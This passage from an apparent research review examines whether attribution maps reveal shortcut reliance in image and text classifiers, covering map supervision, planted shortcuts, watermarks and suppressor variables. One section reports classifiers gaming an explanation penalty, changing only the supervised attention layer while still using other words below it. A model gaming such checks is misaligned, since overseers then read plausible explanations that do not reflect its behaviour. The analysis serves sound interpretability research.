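Map supervision improved the maps most. Invariance and alignment raised the object share by up to 14 percentage points on average but accuracy by at most 1.6. Object-only training improved predictions most, raising accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, with smaller gains in object share.

The 14-point change in object share and the 1.6-point gain in accuracy are in different units, so the gap between them is not in itself a sign of failure. The comparison with object-only training is more informative, because it shows that the same masks could have produced a larger gain in accuracy. Some of the reported gain for every method may also be luck, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of the added term that gave each method its highest accuracy on the random-shortcut test pictures.

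Object-only training worked best with the coloured square and with backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. Removing everything but the object also removes these shortcuts. The gains were smaller and less regular with a tint, which also covers the object and so survives the edit. Accuracy on pictures with the shortcut intact often fell, as expected if the model had stopped using a helpful clue.

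Foreground preference changed in much the same way as robustness, and object-only training produced the clearest shifts. However, this measurement is biased towards object-only training, because the object-only test pictures look just like the extra pictures used in that training. Accuracy on full pictures with a random shortcut doesn't have this bias, and it supports the same ranking of methods.

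The improvement in the maps also depended on which saliency method produced them. It carried over well from plain gradients to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which also use gradients, but only weakly to occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

### Three measures improve and fidelity falls

One ResNet18 was trained with all four methods together on pictures with a shortcut, a coloured square that matched the class in 95% of them. Compared with the baseline, the network was more accurate when the square was random, and it did better with the object alone and worse with the square alone. Its maps also put much more relevance on the object, but the fidelity score fell for the attribution methods tested.

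Like ROAD, the fidelity score that Dembinsky and colleagues used compares removing the most relevant pixels first with removing the least relevant first, usually in 20 steps of 5%. A step counts as 1 if the network still predicts the same class only when the least relevant pixels are removed first, −1 if it does so only when the most relevant are removed first, and 0 otherwise. The score is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the cube of the fraction of steps left, including the current one.

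Dembinsky and colleagues think training changed the maps more than it changed what the network used. The baseline network relied on the square and its maps highlighted the square, so removing the pixels ranked highest by the maps quickly changed the prediction. The trained network still used the square to some extent, but its maps now pointed mostly at the object. Removing the object first would leave the square in place, so the prediction could stay the same for longer.

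The size of the evidence could also have lowered the score. Suppose both maps are perfectly accurate and a prediction changes only when all the evidence for it has been removed. If the square fills 5% of the picture, the prediction changes at the first step and the score is 5.5. If an object fills 20%, the prediction changes at the fourth step and the score is only 2.9, because early steps count the most. A network that had switched completely from a small square to a larger object could therefore get a lower fidelity score even if its maps were flawless.

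When the background was the shortcut and matched the class 95% of the time, object-only training improved accuracy and foreground preference, but fidelity fell for all six attribution methods. Size can't explain this fall, because an object is smaller than its background, so fidelity should have risen. Perhaps the network had come to rely more on the object without a matching change in the maps, which would be the opposite of what Dembinsky and colleagues suggest for the square.

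### The Goodhart argument

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Dembinsky and colleagues apply this to map supervision. Researchers want a network that uses the object, but they can't write that into a loss directly, so they use the agreement between the map and the object mask as a substitute. In a network trained without map supervision, that agreement might be a reasonable sign of what the network uses. But once the agreement is part of the loss, training rewards anything that raises it, including changes to the gradients that hardly affect the predictions, so it stops being a reliable sign.

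The uneven improvement across attribution methods fits this argument, since the maps most like the training target improved the most. But in some settings map supervision changed behaviour as well as the maps, shifting foreground preference towards the object, though less reliably than object-only training did. Dembinsky and colleagues also accept that map supervision can be useful when the marked regions really do cause the label. To test the argument more strictly, they suggest training networks towards deliberately implausible maps and seeing how far the maps can move without the behaviour changing.

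Text classifiers provide clearer evidence of gaming. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained classifiers to judge whether film reviews were positive, with a penalty if the model's top-layer attention didn't match the words people had marked as important. They then measured how well various maps picked out those words, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The supervised attention map's score rose from 35.6 to 78.6. Of the maps made by other methods, ALTI's rose only from 59.0 to 64.5, and DecompX's stayed at about 58. When they looked at each layer separately, only the top one had changed. The model could still use other words in the lower layers, where the penalty didn't apply.

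The model still classified reviews from other sources slightly better, improving from 91.0 to 93.1 on one set. Someone who saw both results might have concluded that the model did better because it relied on the right words.

A map that covers all the layers was harder to shift without changing which words the model relied on. When Ferreira and colleagues used one and forced the penalty to stay low, the supervised map's score rose from 27.9 to 89.1 and the ALTI map's rose to 87.9, so the model probably relied more on the words people had marked as important. But its performance fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on ordinary test sentences, and it got worse on reviews from other sources.

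### When plausible maps go with right answers

Ying and colleagues argue that a map's plausibility is linked to the model's accuracy, but only if the map is faithful. They trained models to answer questions about pictures, such as how many red cubes there are, and measured plausibility by comparing the models' maps with the objects that mattered for each question. Among about 4 million predictions, when the map was faithful, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible maps to about 90% for the most plausible. When the map wasn't faithful, its plausibility made essentially no difference to accuracy.

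This result is sensible, but it concerns individual predictions, while the before-and-after test compares whole models. Across whole models, Ying and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between average plausibility and accuracy, with a margin of error of 0.19. The pattern in individual predictions could also arise if models tend to both find the right object and answer correctly when the question is easy. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship may not be causal.

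Their best model is itself an example of the weak link. These are some of their results on computer-generated scenes, where the accuracies are for test questions whose usual answers differ from those in training:

| Training | Accuracy | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 28.8 |
| Alignment only | 41.6% | 37.2 |
| Object-only pictures | 40.9% | 16.3 |
| All four objectives (VisFIS) | 43.8% | 22.7 |

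The full method was the most accurate, but its maps were less plausible than those from ordinary training. Alignment improved both accuracy and plausibility. It was also slightly more accurate than object-only training, the reverse of what Dembinsky and colleagues found. This may be because Ying and colleagues' models received a list of detected objects instead of pixels, and the shortcut lay mostly in the wording of the questions.

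Ying and colleagues also tried to predict how well a model would do on the unusual questions. Its accuracy on ordinary questions had a correlation of 0.86 with its accuracy on the unusual ones. Adding measurements of whether the model used the right objects did not improve the prediction, and neither did adding plausibility and fidelity.

### Gains that don't depend on the right region

When map supervision makes a model more accurate, the gain may not depend on where the mask is. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, retrained two such methods with the wrong regions. Without supervision, accuracy was 40.1% on test questions whose typical answers differed from those in training. One of the methods, HINT, raised it to 48.2% with the regions people had marked, 48.0% with irrelevant regions, and 48.1% with random regions that changed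 on every pass through the data.

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the supervision helped by disrupting what the model had learned about typical answers. A crude penalty that pushed down the score of every answer, right or wrong, worked just as well, reaching 48.9%.

Training with random regions is an essential control, and VisFIS passed it. With random regions, its accuracy on the computer-generated scenes was 33.3%, below that of ordinary training. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that the tests themselves are poor, because the model's input often lacks the object relevant to the question, so looking in the right place can't improve the answer. In one dataset, matching objects by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 were.

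In image classifiers, too, maps that fit the object better do not reliably go with higher accuracy. In *From Attribution to Action* (2025), training a classifier's maps to match the brightness of the picture worked better than leaving them unsupervised. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) supervised Grad-CAM maps with either accurate object masks or rough regions from CLIP. On photographs of pets, a vision transformer's maps had an IoU with the object of 80% after training with the masks and 3% after training with CLIP's regions, but its accuracy was nearly the same, at 85.5% with the masks and 85.9% with CLIP's regions. Across six networks and three datasets, the accurate masks gave higher accuracy in only half of the 18 comparisons.

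The accurate masks improved fidelity in deletion and insertion tests, and they often raised accuracy compared with ordinary training. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit may be better maps. But they tested on ordinary pictures, where the background can still help, so a network that had stopped relying on it would have had no advantage.

### The same masks used in two ways

Some supervised models generalise better, as Chefer and colleagues' transformers did on unusual photographs. In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the map from that of the mask by giving the same masks to three methods. One used a map penalty. The other two edited the training pictures, one by removing backgrounds at random and the other by swapping them. Across two datasets and three networks, average accuracy was 68.6% with the map penalty, 67.6% with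 background removal and 67.4% with swaps.

This seems to contradict Dembinsky and colleagues, but the map penalty was unusual. It finds the image regions that best support the prediction, runs the network on those regions with the rest hidden, and penalises the network's confidence if they lie off the object. It therefore acts on the network's output on edited pictures, which is much closer to behaviour than a gradient is and harder to improve by changing the map alone. The test pictures also kept their original backgrounds, so the small advantage is in ordinary accuracy and is only weak evidence about reliance on the background.

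Chen and colleagues also ran XIL, an older method that suppresses relevance outside the mask, on ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Pointing game, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 86.3% → 92.0% | 70.3% → 72.7% |
| Vision transformer | 87.0% → 91.0% | 79.1% → 70.1% |

The most relevant region fell on the object more often in both networks, by similar amounts, but one network's accuracy rose by 2.4 points and the other's fell by 9 points.

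## Testing attribution maps on models with a known shortcut

In most before-and-after experiments, nobody knows exactly how much either model relies on the background, so a misleading map is hard to recognise. Several groups have therefore trained models on data with a planted shortcut, checked that the models use it, and compared these models' maps with those of models that don't. The maps identified the shortcut almost perfectly in some of these experiments, but in others they looked much the same whether or not the model used it.

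### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the picture. They ask whether an explanation of the model's answers would alert her to this.

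The experiments used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray ("bone age"), grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. The planted shortcuts were a text tag, a striped pattern and a blur over the background. Each shortcut appeared with only one class. In the bone age task, for instance, the tag "MGH" marked the X-rays of children before puberty. The networks were ResNet-50s and a small convolutional network, with five random seeds for each condition.

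Training on such data doesn't guarantee that a network uses the shortcut, so Adebayo and colleagues measured whether it did. They took images without the shortcut that the model had not assigned to the linked class $j$, added the shortcut, and counted how often the answer changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{answer is } j \text{ with the shortcut} \;\big|\; \text{answer is not } j \text{ without it}\big)$$

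If adding the tag to 100 such X-rays makes the model answer "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.90. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as shortcut models, and those that scored below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts counted as normal. A normal model can still react to the tag, because its logits may shift considerably without changing its answer.

To compare maps, the experimenters used SSIM, a measure of how similar two pictures look, which is 1 for identical pictures. They treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Four comparisons matter here, where a "marked" image is one that contains the shortcut:

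- K-SSD, for known shortcuts, compares a shortcut model's map of a marked image with an ideal map that has relevance only on the shortcut. It should be high.
- CCM, the cause-for-concern measure, compares the maps that a shortcut model and a normal model give for an unmarked image. It imitates a user who doesn't know the shortcut and has only ordinary images to inspect. It should be low, because otherwise the faulty model looks normal.
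- FAM, the false alarm measure, compares the two models' maps of a marked image. It should also be low.
- FAM-GT compares a normal model's map of a marked image with the ideal map for the shortcut model. If it is high, the normal model appears to rely on the shortcut.

These results are for the tag in two of the tasks. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network.

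| Task and method | K-SSD | FAM-GT | FAM | CCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Bone age, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Bone age, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Bone age, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Dogs, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
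| Dogs, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The shortcut models' maps (first column) resemble the ideal tag-only map at least moderately, but the normal models' maps resemble it almost as much. With the plain gradient on dogs, the normal model's map matches it better than the map of the model that relies on the tag. If debiasing had turned the tag-reliant model into the normal one, comparing the scores before and after would have suggested that the tag had become slightly more important.

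In nearly every row, adding the tag also made the two models' maps more alike, even though only one of the models used it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the CCM that the maps don't reveal a shortcut the user doesn't know about, but their values don't quite show this. Except for Guided Backpropagation, the values are 0.32–0.42 across the three tasks, which is weak similarity by their own scale, so the faulty model's maps looked different from the normal model's. The maps of two normal models with different seeds might differ just as much, in which case the engineer could learn nothing from the difference, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

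The blurred background was harder to detect, even for someone looking for it. K-SSD was only 0.13–0.35 across tasks and methods, while FAM was 0.33–0.73. This matters for backgrounds in particular, because a blur covers a large area and has no edges. The result is a little uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49–0.92 for what appears to be the same K-SSD comparison on bone age.

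### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use explanations to reject a faulty model. They showed the output of dog-breed classifiers to 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told a random half of the participants about possible shortcuts.

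Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps and some saw only the model's predictions. Others saw one of two explanations that aren't maps. TCAV measures how sensitive a class's logit is to a concept, such as a tag, that the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by how much they affected the model's result on a test image. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
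|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw the maps gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, one point lower than people who saw only predictions. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so these participants were undecided about a model they should have rejected. Warning them about possible shortcuts did not lower the median. The only group that rejected the shortcut model received TCAV explanations and the warning.

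Medians on a five-point scale are a crude measure, and the study doesn't show how people with more practice would have done. Still, the result is much less favourable to explanations than the husky experiment, in which most students noticed the snow. In that experiment, the snow was a large and obvious part of the scene, and two of the ten predictions were visible mistakes that pointed to it.

### A classifier trained to read the maps

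Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the measures were at fault. They made artificial heatmaps for a task with two simple shapes and a stripe as the shortcut. In the ideal set, the shortcut model's heatmaps highlighted the stripe whenever it was present, and the normal model's always highlighted the shape. The random set was pure noise, and the noisy set was a mixture of the two.

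| Artificial maps | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | EDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.823 |
| Noisy | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.702 |
| Random | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

Perfect maps got a FAM of 0.99, which would normally mean they failed completely, and random maps got almost the same score. This is likely because SSIM increases when two maps agree in the large areas where neither has much relevance. This may also have inflated the FAM-GT figures for the tag, so the normal models' maps may not have highlighted it as strongly as those figures suggest.

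The proposed replacement, EDS, measures how well a second network can tell the two kinds of model apart by their maps:

1. Train 100 shortcut models and 100 normal models with different starting weights.
2. Make maps with 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to predict which kind of model produced each map.
3. Test this classifier on maps from the remaining 30 models of each kind, using new images.

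Its accuracy is the EDS, and 0.5 means that it found no useful information in the maps. The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds, the best possible classifier has an average loss, in bits, of

$$1 - D_{\text{JS}}$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if both kinds of model produce the same distribution of maps and 1 if their maps never coincide. Cardozo and colleagues' classifiers usually fell short of the best possible one, so they reported accuracy instead of the loss. Even the ideal maps scored only 0.823, because on unmarked images from the class without the stripe, both models' maps highlighted the shape.

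They then tested Integrated Gradients on real networks and two sets of computer-generated shapes. With a square, a stripe or noise as the shortcut, EDS was 0.72–0.83 on flat shapes and 0.99–1.00 on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even for unmarked images from classes unrelated to the shortcut, although a person would have seen no obvious sign of the shortcut in the maps for those images.

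So the maps contained information about the model's training that SSIM had not detected. But the engineer with the knee X-rays could not have used it, because the classifier had learned from 70 models with that exact shortcut. It is also unclear what the classifier detected. Training on altered images may change a network's maps in ways unrelated to how much relevance the shortcut gets. A consistent difference between the maps from before and after debiasing can therefore show that training changed the network, but not that the network now relies less on the background.

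### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark and colleagues set out to check the conclusion that researchers had drawn from the horse pictures, that a map highlights a watermark because the model has learned to use it. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and added a translucent watermark near the top of some of them. In the class-linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did, and the last version had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version, with five starting points for each of five random splits of the data, and tested them on all three. The scores are AUCs (the paper writes AUROC):

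| Training data | Class-linked test data | Balanced test data | No watermarks in test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The class-linked model's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class, which shows that it had learned the shortcut. The balanced model did about equally well on all three test sets.

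Next, they gave every model the same test pictures twice, once with the watermark and once without, and computed how much relevance fell on the watermark's pixels:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average } |R_i| \text{ over the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average } |R_i| \text{ over the whole picture}}$$

RIW stands for relative importance on the watermark, and $|R_i|$ is the absolute relevance of pixel $i$, averaged over the three colour channels. A score of 1 means the watermark's pixels got no more relevance than average. The watermark covers 1,983 of the picture's 16,384 pixels (12%), so a score of 2 means it got 24% of all relevance.

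They tested five methods. Gradient SHAP is a close relative of Integrated Gradients, and Deconvolution, like Guided Backpropagation, filters the signals that it passes back through the network. The two versions of LRP are the basic rule with a small stabilising term (LRP-ε) and a variant that weights positive and negative contributions separately (LRP-αβ). These are the average scores for cat pictures with the watermark:

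| Method | Class-linked model | Balanced model | Never-watermarked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.99 and 1.24. The watermark therefore got extra relevance in every model, most of all in the one trained on images without watermarks. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied between images.

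Clark and colleagues summarised this with $R^2$, the share of the variation in RIW that a factor explains. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45–67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark was linked to the class or balanced in training explained 2–3%.

The second figure understates how much the link mattered, because it pools pictures with and without the watermark. The link could have little effect on the half without a watermark, and the difference between the two halves adds variation that the link can't explain. A rough calculation from the published means and standard errors, using only cat pictures with the watermark, suggests that the link explains about 11% of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. These shares are still small, and on many individual pictures the balanced model's score would exceed the class-linked model's typical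 score.

### Edges and pixel values

For comparison, Clark and colleagues computed the same score for maps made without a model. They applied a Laplace filter, which picks out edges by responding where a pixel differs from its neighbours. It scored 1.79 on watermarked cats, between the Integrated Gradients scores for the balanced and class-linked models. Using the image's brightness as the relevance map gave 1.40. An RIW of 1.8 alone therefore doesn't show that a map contains any information about the network.

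They concluded that the maps mainly reflect salience, or how much a structure stands out in the picture. To separate the effect of edges from that of brightness, they repeated the experiment with inverted colour coding, which gave dark pixels high values and light pixels low ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about equally well, but the light watermark now had values near zero. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra relevance. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave it less relevance than the same area got without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did too, except in the never-watermarked model, where there was no visible shift.

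For methods that use black as the reference, the choice of reference explains this reversal more simply than salience does. With a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives almost no relevance to pixels near zero, however much the network depends on them. The watermark is equally visible to a person under either coding. Part of what Clark and colleagues call salience is therefore a known effect of the reference, and a different reference would change it.

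Their second study used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In the class-linked version, they darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The AUC of the model trained on the class-linked version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data, so it relied heavily on lightness.

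They then measured the share of relevance assigned to the lightness channel. For every method except Deconvolution, brightening a picture raised this share and darkening it lowered it, regardless of the training data. For the class-linked model, darkness was as good a clue to an animal as brightness was to a vehicle, but these methods assigned lightness less relevance when darkness was the clue. Deconvolution came closer to the desired result. Both changes raised the relevance of lightness in the class-linked model, and neither had a noticeable effect in the other two.

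### Sensitivity without learning

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend mainly on low-level features of the test picture and are "largely independent of the actual model", though they add that training had some influence. Their data support a narrower conclusion, because they did not measure how much each model's output changed when the watermark appeared.

A watermark can affect the output of a model trained without any. The AUC of the model trained without watermarks was 0.898 on clean pictures, 0.871 when half of each class had the watermark, and 0.847 when most of the dogs had it. If the watermark had only added equal noise to every picture, there would be little reason to expect the last figure to be lower than the second. The pattern suggests that the watermark, on average, pushed the model's answer towards "cat". The high relevance on the watermark could therefore correctly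 describe what affected the output, and would be wrong only if read as a description of what the model had learned from its training data.

Taking absolute values also hides whether the effects of different parts of the watermark add up or cancel out. Suppose that in the class-linked model, two parts of the watermark each add 3 to the "dog" logit, while in the balanced model, one part adds 3 and the other subtracts 3. The absolute values sum to 6 in both models, but the whole watermark adds 6 to the logit in the class-linked model and nothing in the balanced one. Absolute relevance makes the two models look equally dependent on the watermark, although removing it would change only the class-linked model's logit.

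The maps are hardest to defend on the balanced model. Its AUC hardly depended on the watermark, yet Integrated Gradients gave the watermark a score of 1.72, close to the class-linked model's 1.89. This score may be legitimate too. The watermark is translucent, so the network may use its pixels to work out what is underneath. The watermark would then be a suppressor, a feature that contains no information about the class but helps the network remove interference from one that does. Its pixels would affect the output without being a shortcut.

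Clark and colleagues ran every model on each picture with and without the watermark, so they could have compared the change in the logits with the relevance for each picture. That comparison would show whether the maps were wrong about the models' sensitivity to the watermark or only uninformative about what the models had learned. The experiment does establish that relevance on a watermark isn't evidence that the training data linked the watermark to a class.

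### Experiments in which the maps responded

In other experiments, maps did follow what the model learned. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, trained networks to tell horses from zebras, using training sets that differed in the share of zebra pictures with a watermark in a random corner. They then computed LRP maps for a test set in which every picture had a watermark, and ranked 12 regions, such as the eyes, the mane and the watermark, by average relevance.

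The watermark ranked higher in models trained on more watermarked zebras. It stood out clearly once about 15% of the training zebras had it, while test accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. The test pictures were the same for every model, so their edges and brightness can't explain why the ranking changed. Hinns and Martens averaged positive and negative relevance over each region before taking the absolute value, so opposing contributions cancelled out, which may explain part of the contrast with Clark and colleagues.

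Their results also show that a map can be a poor gauge of how large a change is. Beyond the 25% mark, the watermark's average rank rose only from about 2.3 to 1.5, since 1 is the highest possible rank, while the accuracy gap between watermarked and clean pictures grew from 3.6 to 50 points. At 50 points, the network classified every watermarked picture as a zebra and every clean one as a horse. When the watermark first stood out in the maps, accuracy had barely changed, so the experiment doesn't independently confirm that the model already relied on it.

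The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes an even clearer success. A small network learned to separate pictures of cats from pictures of cars when every car picture had a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in its top left corner. Another network learned from the same pictures without the square.

| Network | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy, marked pictures | Gradient peak on square, marked pictures | Grad-CAM peak on square, marked pictures |
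|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | 86.5% | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | 63.0% | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |

The square was easy to see in the marked pictures, but for the network that had never learned to use it, the most relevant point was elsewhere. Unlike Clark and colleagues' watermark, the square covered only a corner of the picture and disturbed this network only slightly. It also appeared on all the cars and none of the cats, a much stronger link than 80% against 20%. The results come from one network of each kind. They also concern only the most relevant point, so the square may still have received more relevance than its size warranted.

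The map of a clean picture can also reveal the shortcut, because the absence of the square is evidence for "cat". In the network trained with the square, the Grad-CAM peak fell on the empty corner in 92% of clean pictures, and the gradient peak in 56%. Birchfield counts this in favour of Grad-CAM. The comparison lacks the other network's results on clean pictures, which would show how often the peak falls on that corner anyway.

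### Which images to compare

To confirm a suspected shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain it and explaining the logit of the class linked to it. For the mallard in the forest, that means mapping the "landbird" logit, because the trees are evidence for a landbird. A map of the "waterbird" logit for a mallard on a lake is also suitable. But an average over a mixed test set, with each image explained for the class the model chose, combines images in which the shortcut supports the explained class with images in which it doesn't.

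Each picture should also have a partner without the shortcut. The partner shows how much relevance the region would have received anyway, because of its position or what else is there. Clark and colleagues' figures for cats and Integrated Gradients show what this adds:

| Model | RIW with watermark | RIW without watermark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 1.89 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| Balanced | 1.72 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
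| Never-watermarked | 2.44 | 1.17 | 1.27 |

The differences between the two maps are due only to the watermark. For birds, the paired image could show the same mallard pasted onto a lake or a neutral background. The same two runs also give the change in the model's logits, so the experimenter can check the map against measured reliance. Pairs solve only part of the problem, because the maps differ almost as much for the balanced model as for the class-linked model.

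### Why a control model is necessary

These figures could easily mislead someone who compared only two models. If a researcher debiased the class-linked model by retraining it without watermarked pictures, its RIW would rise from 1.89 to 2.44, so the share of relevance on the watermark would rise from 23% to 30%, and the debiasing would look like a failure. Retraining on balanced pictures instead would lower the RIW to 1.72 and the share to 21%. The researcher might be disappointed by that result, although this is about as low as the score gets in a model that has no use for the shortcut.

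The missing reference point is a control model with the same architecture, trained on the same task but with data in which the shortcut is present and doesn't predict the label. Clark and colleagues' balanced model fits this description. Their model trained on images without watermarks is a less suitable control, because the watermark affects its output by being unfamiliar. For birds, the control would be a network trained on pictures in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water.

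Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a whole benchmark around pairs of models with known differences. They pasted objects from ten classes into scenes from ten classes, in every combination, and gave each picture two labels. One network learned to name the object and another to name the scene. Each network's accuracy confirmed what it used:

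| Network | Full picture | Object removed | Scene replaced with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Names the scene | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Both networks see the same pasted dog in the same bedroom, but only one of them needs the dog. Yang and Kim's model contrast score is the average relevance per pixel on the object in the first network minus that in the second:

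$$\text{MCS} = G_{\text{object}}(f_{\text{names object}}) - G_{\text{object}}(f_{\text{names scene}})$$

An attribution method should give a large positive score here. If it doesn't, it is unlikely to detect the smaller change that debiasing usually produces. The subtraction also exposes a method that gives every pixel zero relevance. Such a method would pass a test that only required low relevance on unimportant objects.

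Their input dependence rate requires only the scene classifier. It measures how often an attribution method gives the pasted object less relevance than the part of the scene it covers. In most of the correctly classified pictures, removing the object made the classifier more confident, so the object was less useful for classification than the scene underneath. If an attribution method still gives the object more relevance in these pictures, it is responding to something other than the object's usefulness, perhaps its sharp outline.

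A control model free of the shortcut gives the before-and-after test a scale. Suppose the object share is 40% in the baseline model and 60% in the control, and debiasing raises it to 55%. The debiased model has then covered three-quarters of the distance, but its reliance on the background may not have fallen by three-quarters, because map scores and reliance don't always change at the same rate, as the zebra experiment showed. If the control's share is only 42%, the same 55% needs another explanation. Map supervision, for example, could move relevance onto the object without changing the predictions. Training several seeds of each model would show whether the differences are larger than chance variation.

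The experimenter must verify that the control is free of the shortcut by editing pictures, not by looking at its maps. A spurious score below 0.1 is the minimum requirement, and the change in logits is a stricter check. Building a control also requires knowing the shortcut, so this method doesn't help the engineer with the knee X-rays, but anyone testing a debiasing method against a particular background already knows it.

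## Why an attribution map can mislead about the model's reasons

The watermark experiments did not establish why a map assigns relevance to a region that the model has not learned to link with a class. Several causes are possible, and some affect a map even when it is computed correctly.

### A background that cancels out the lighting

Suppose that every picture has only two pixels, one on the object and one on the background. The label is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The lighting is −2 on a dull day, 0 on an average day and 2 on a bright day, and each is equally common for both kinds of bird. The object pixel is the label plus the lighting, and the background pixel is the lighting alone. The best model subtracts the background from the object:

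$$z = \text{object} - \text{background} = (\text{label} + \text{lighting}) - \text{lighting} = \text{label}$$

| Picture | Object pixel | Background pixel | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, bright day | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Waterbird, average day | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Waterbird, dull day | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Landbird, bright day | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Landbird, average day | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Landbird, dull day | −3 | −2 | −1 |

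This model gets every picture right. A model given only the object pixel could not distinguish a waterbird on an average day from a landbird on a bright day, because the pixel is 1 in both. It could get at most two-thirds of the pictures right.

The gradient is 1 for the object and −1 for the background, so half of the absolute relevance falls on the background. Yet the background pixel contains no information about the label. It is a suppressor, as the translucent watermark may have been. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) analyses an almost identical example and suggests that lighting, weather and things that partly cover the object can act as suppressors in photographs.

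In their noisier version, random disturbances affect both pixels and are only partly correlated. The best linear model then has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{|w_{\text{background}}|}{|w_{\text{object}}|} = |c|\, \frac{s_{\text{object}}}{s_{\text{background}}}$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the two disturbances and $s$ is the size of each. If the correlation is 0.8 and the object's disturbance is twice as large, the background gets 1.6 times the object's weight. The object's share of a gradient map is then only 38%, although the object is the only source of information about the label.

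Such a model relies on the background in the sense used so far. If someone changes the background pixel of the bright-day landbird from 2 to −2 and leaves the object pixel alone, the logit rises from −1 to 3 and the answer becomes "waterbird". But the model does not use the background as evidence for either bird. If the light changes, both pixels change together and the logit stays the same.

A background swap can't by itself show whether the background is a shortcut to the label or a suppressor, which the model uses only to correct for something else, such as lighting. Pasting a sunlit bird into a dark forest would also mislead a model that uses the background to correct for lighting. Testing the model on backgrounds alone can help, because it should beat guessing on those pictures only if the background is a shortcut.

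Fidelity tests don't reveal the problem. Setting the background pixel to 0 lowers accuracy from 100% to 67%, so a deletion test would confirm that the background matters. Using map supervision to force all the relevance onto the object would make the model lose a third of its correct answers.

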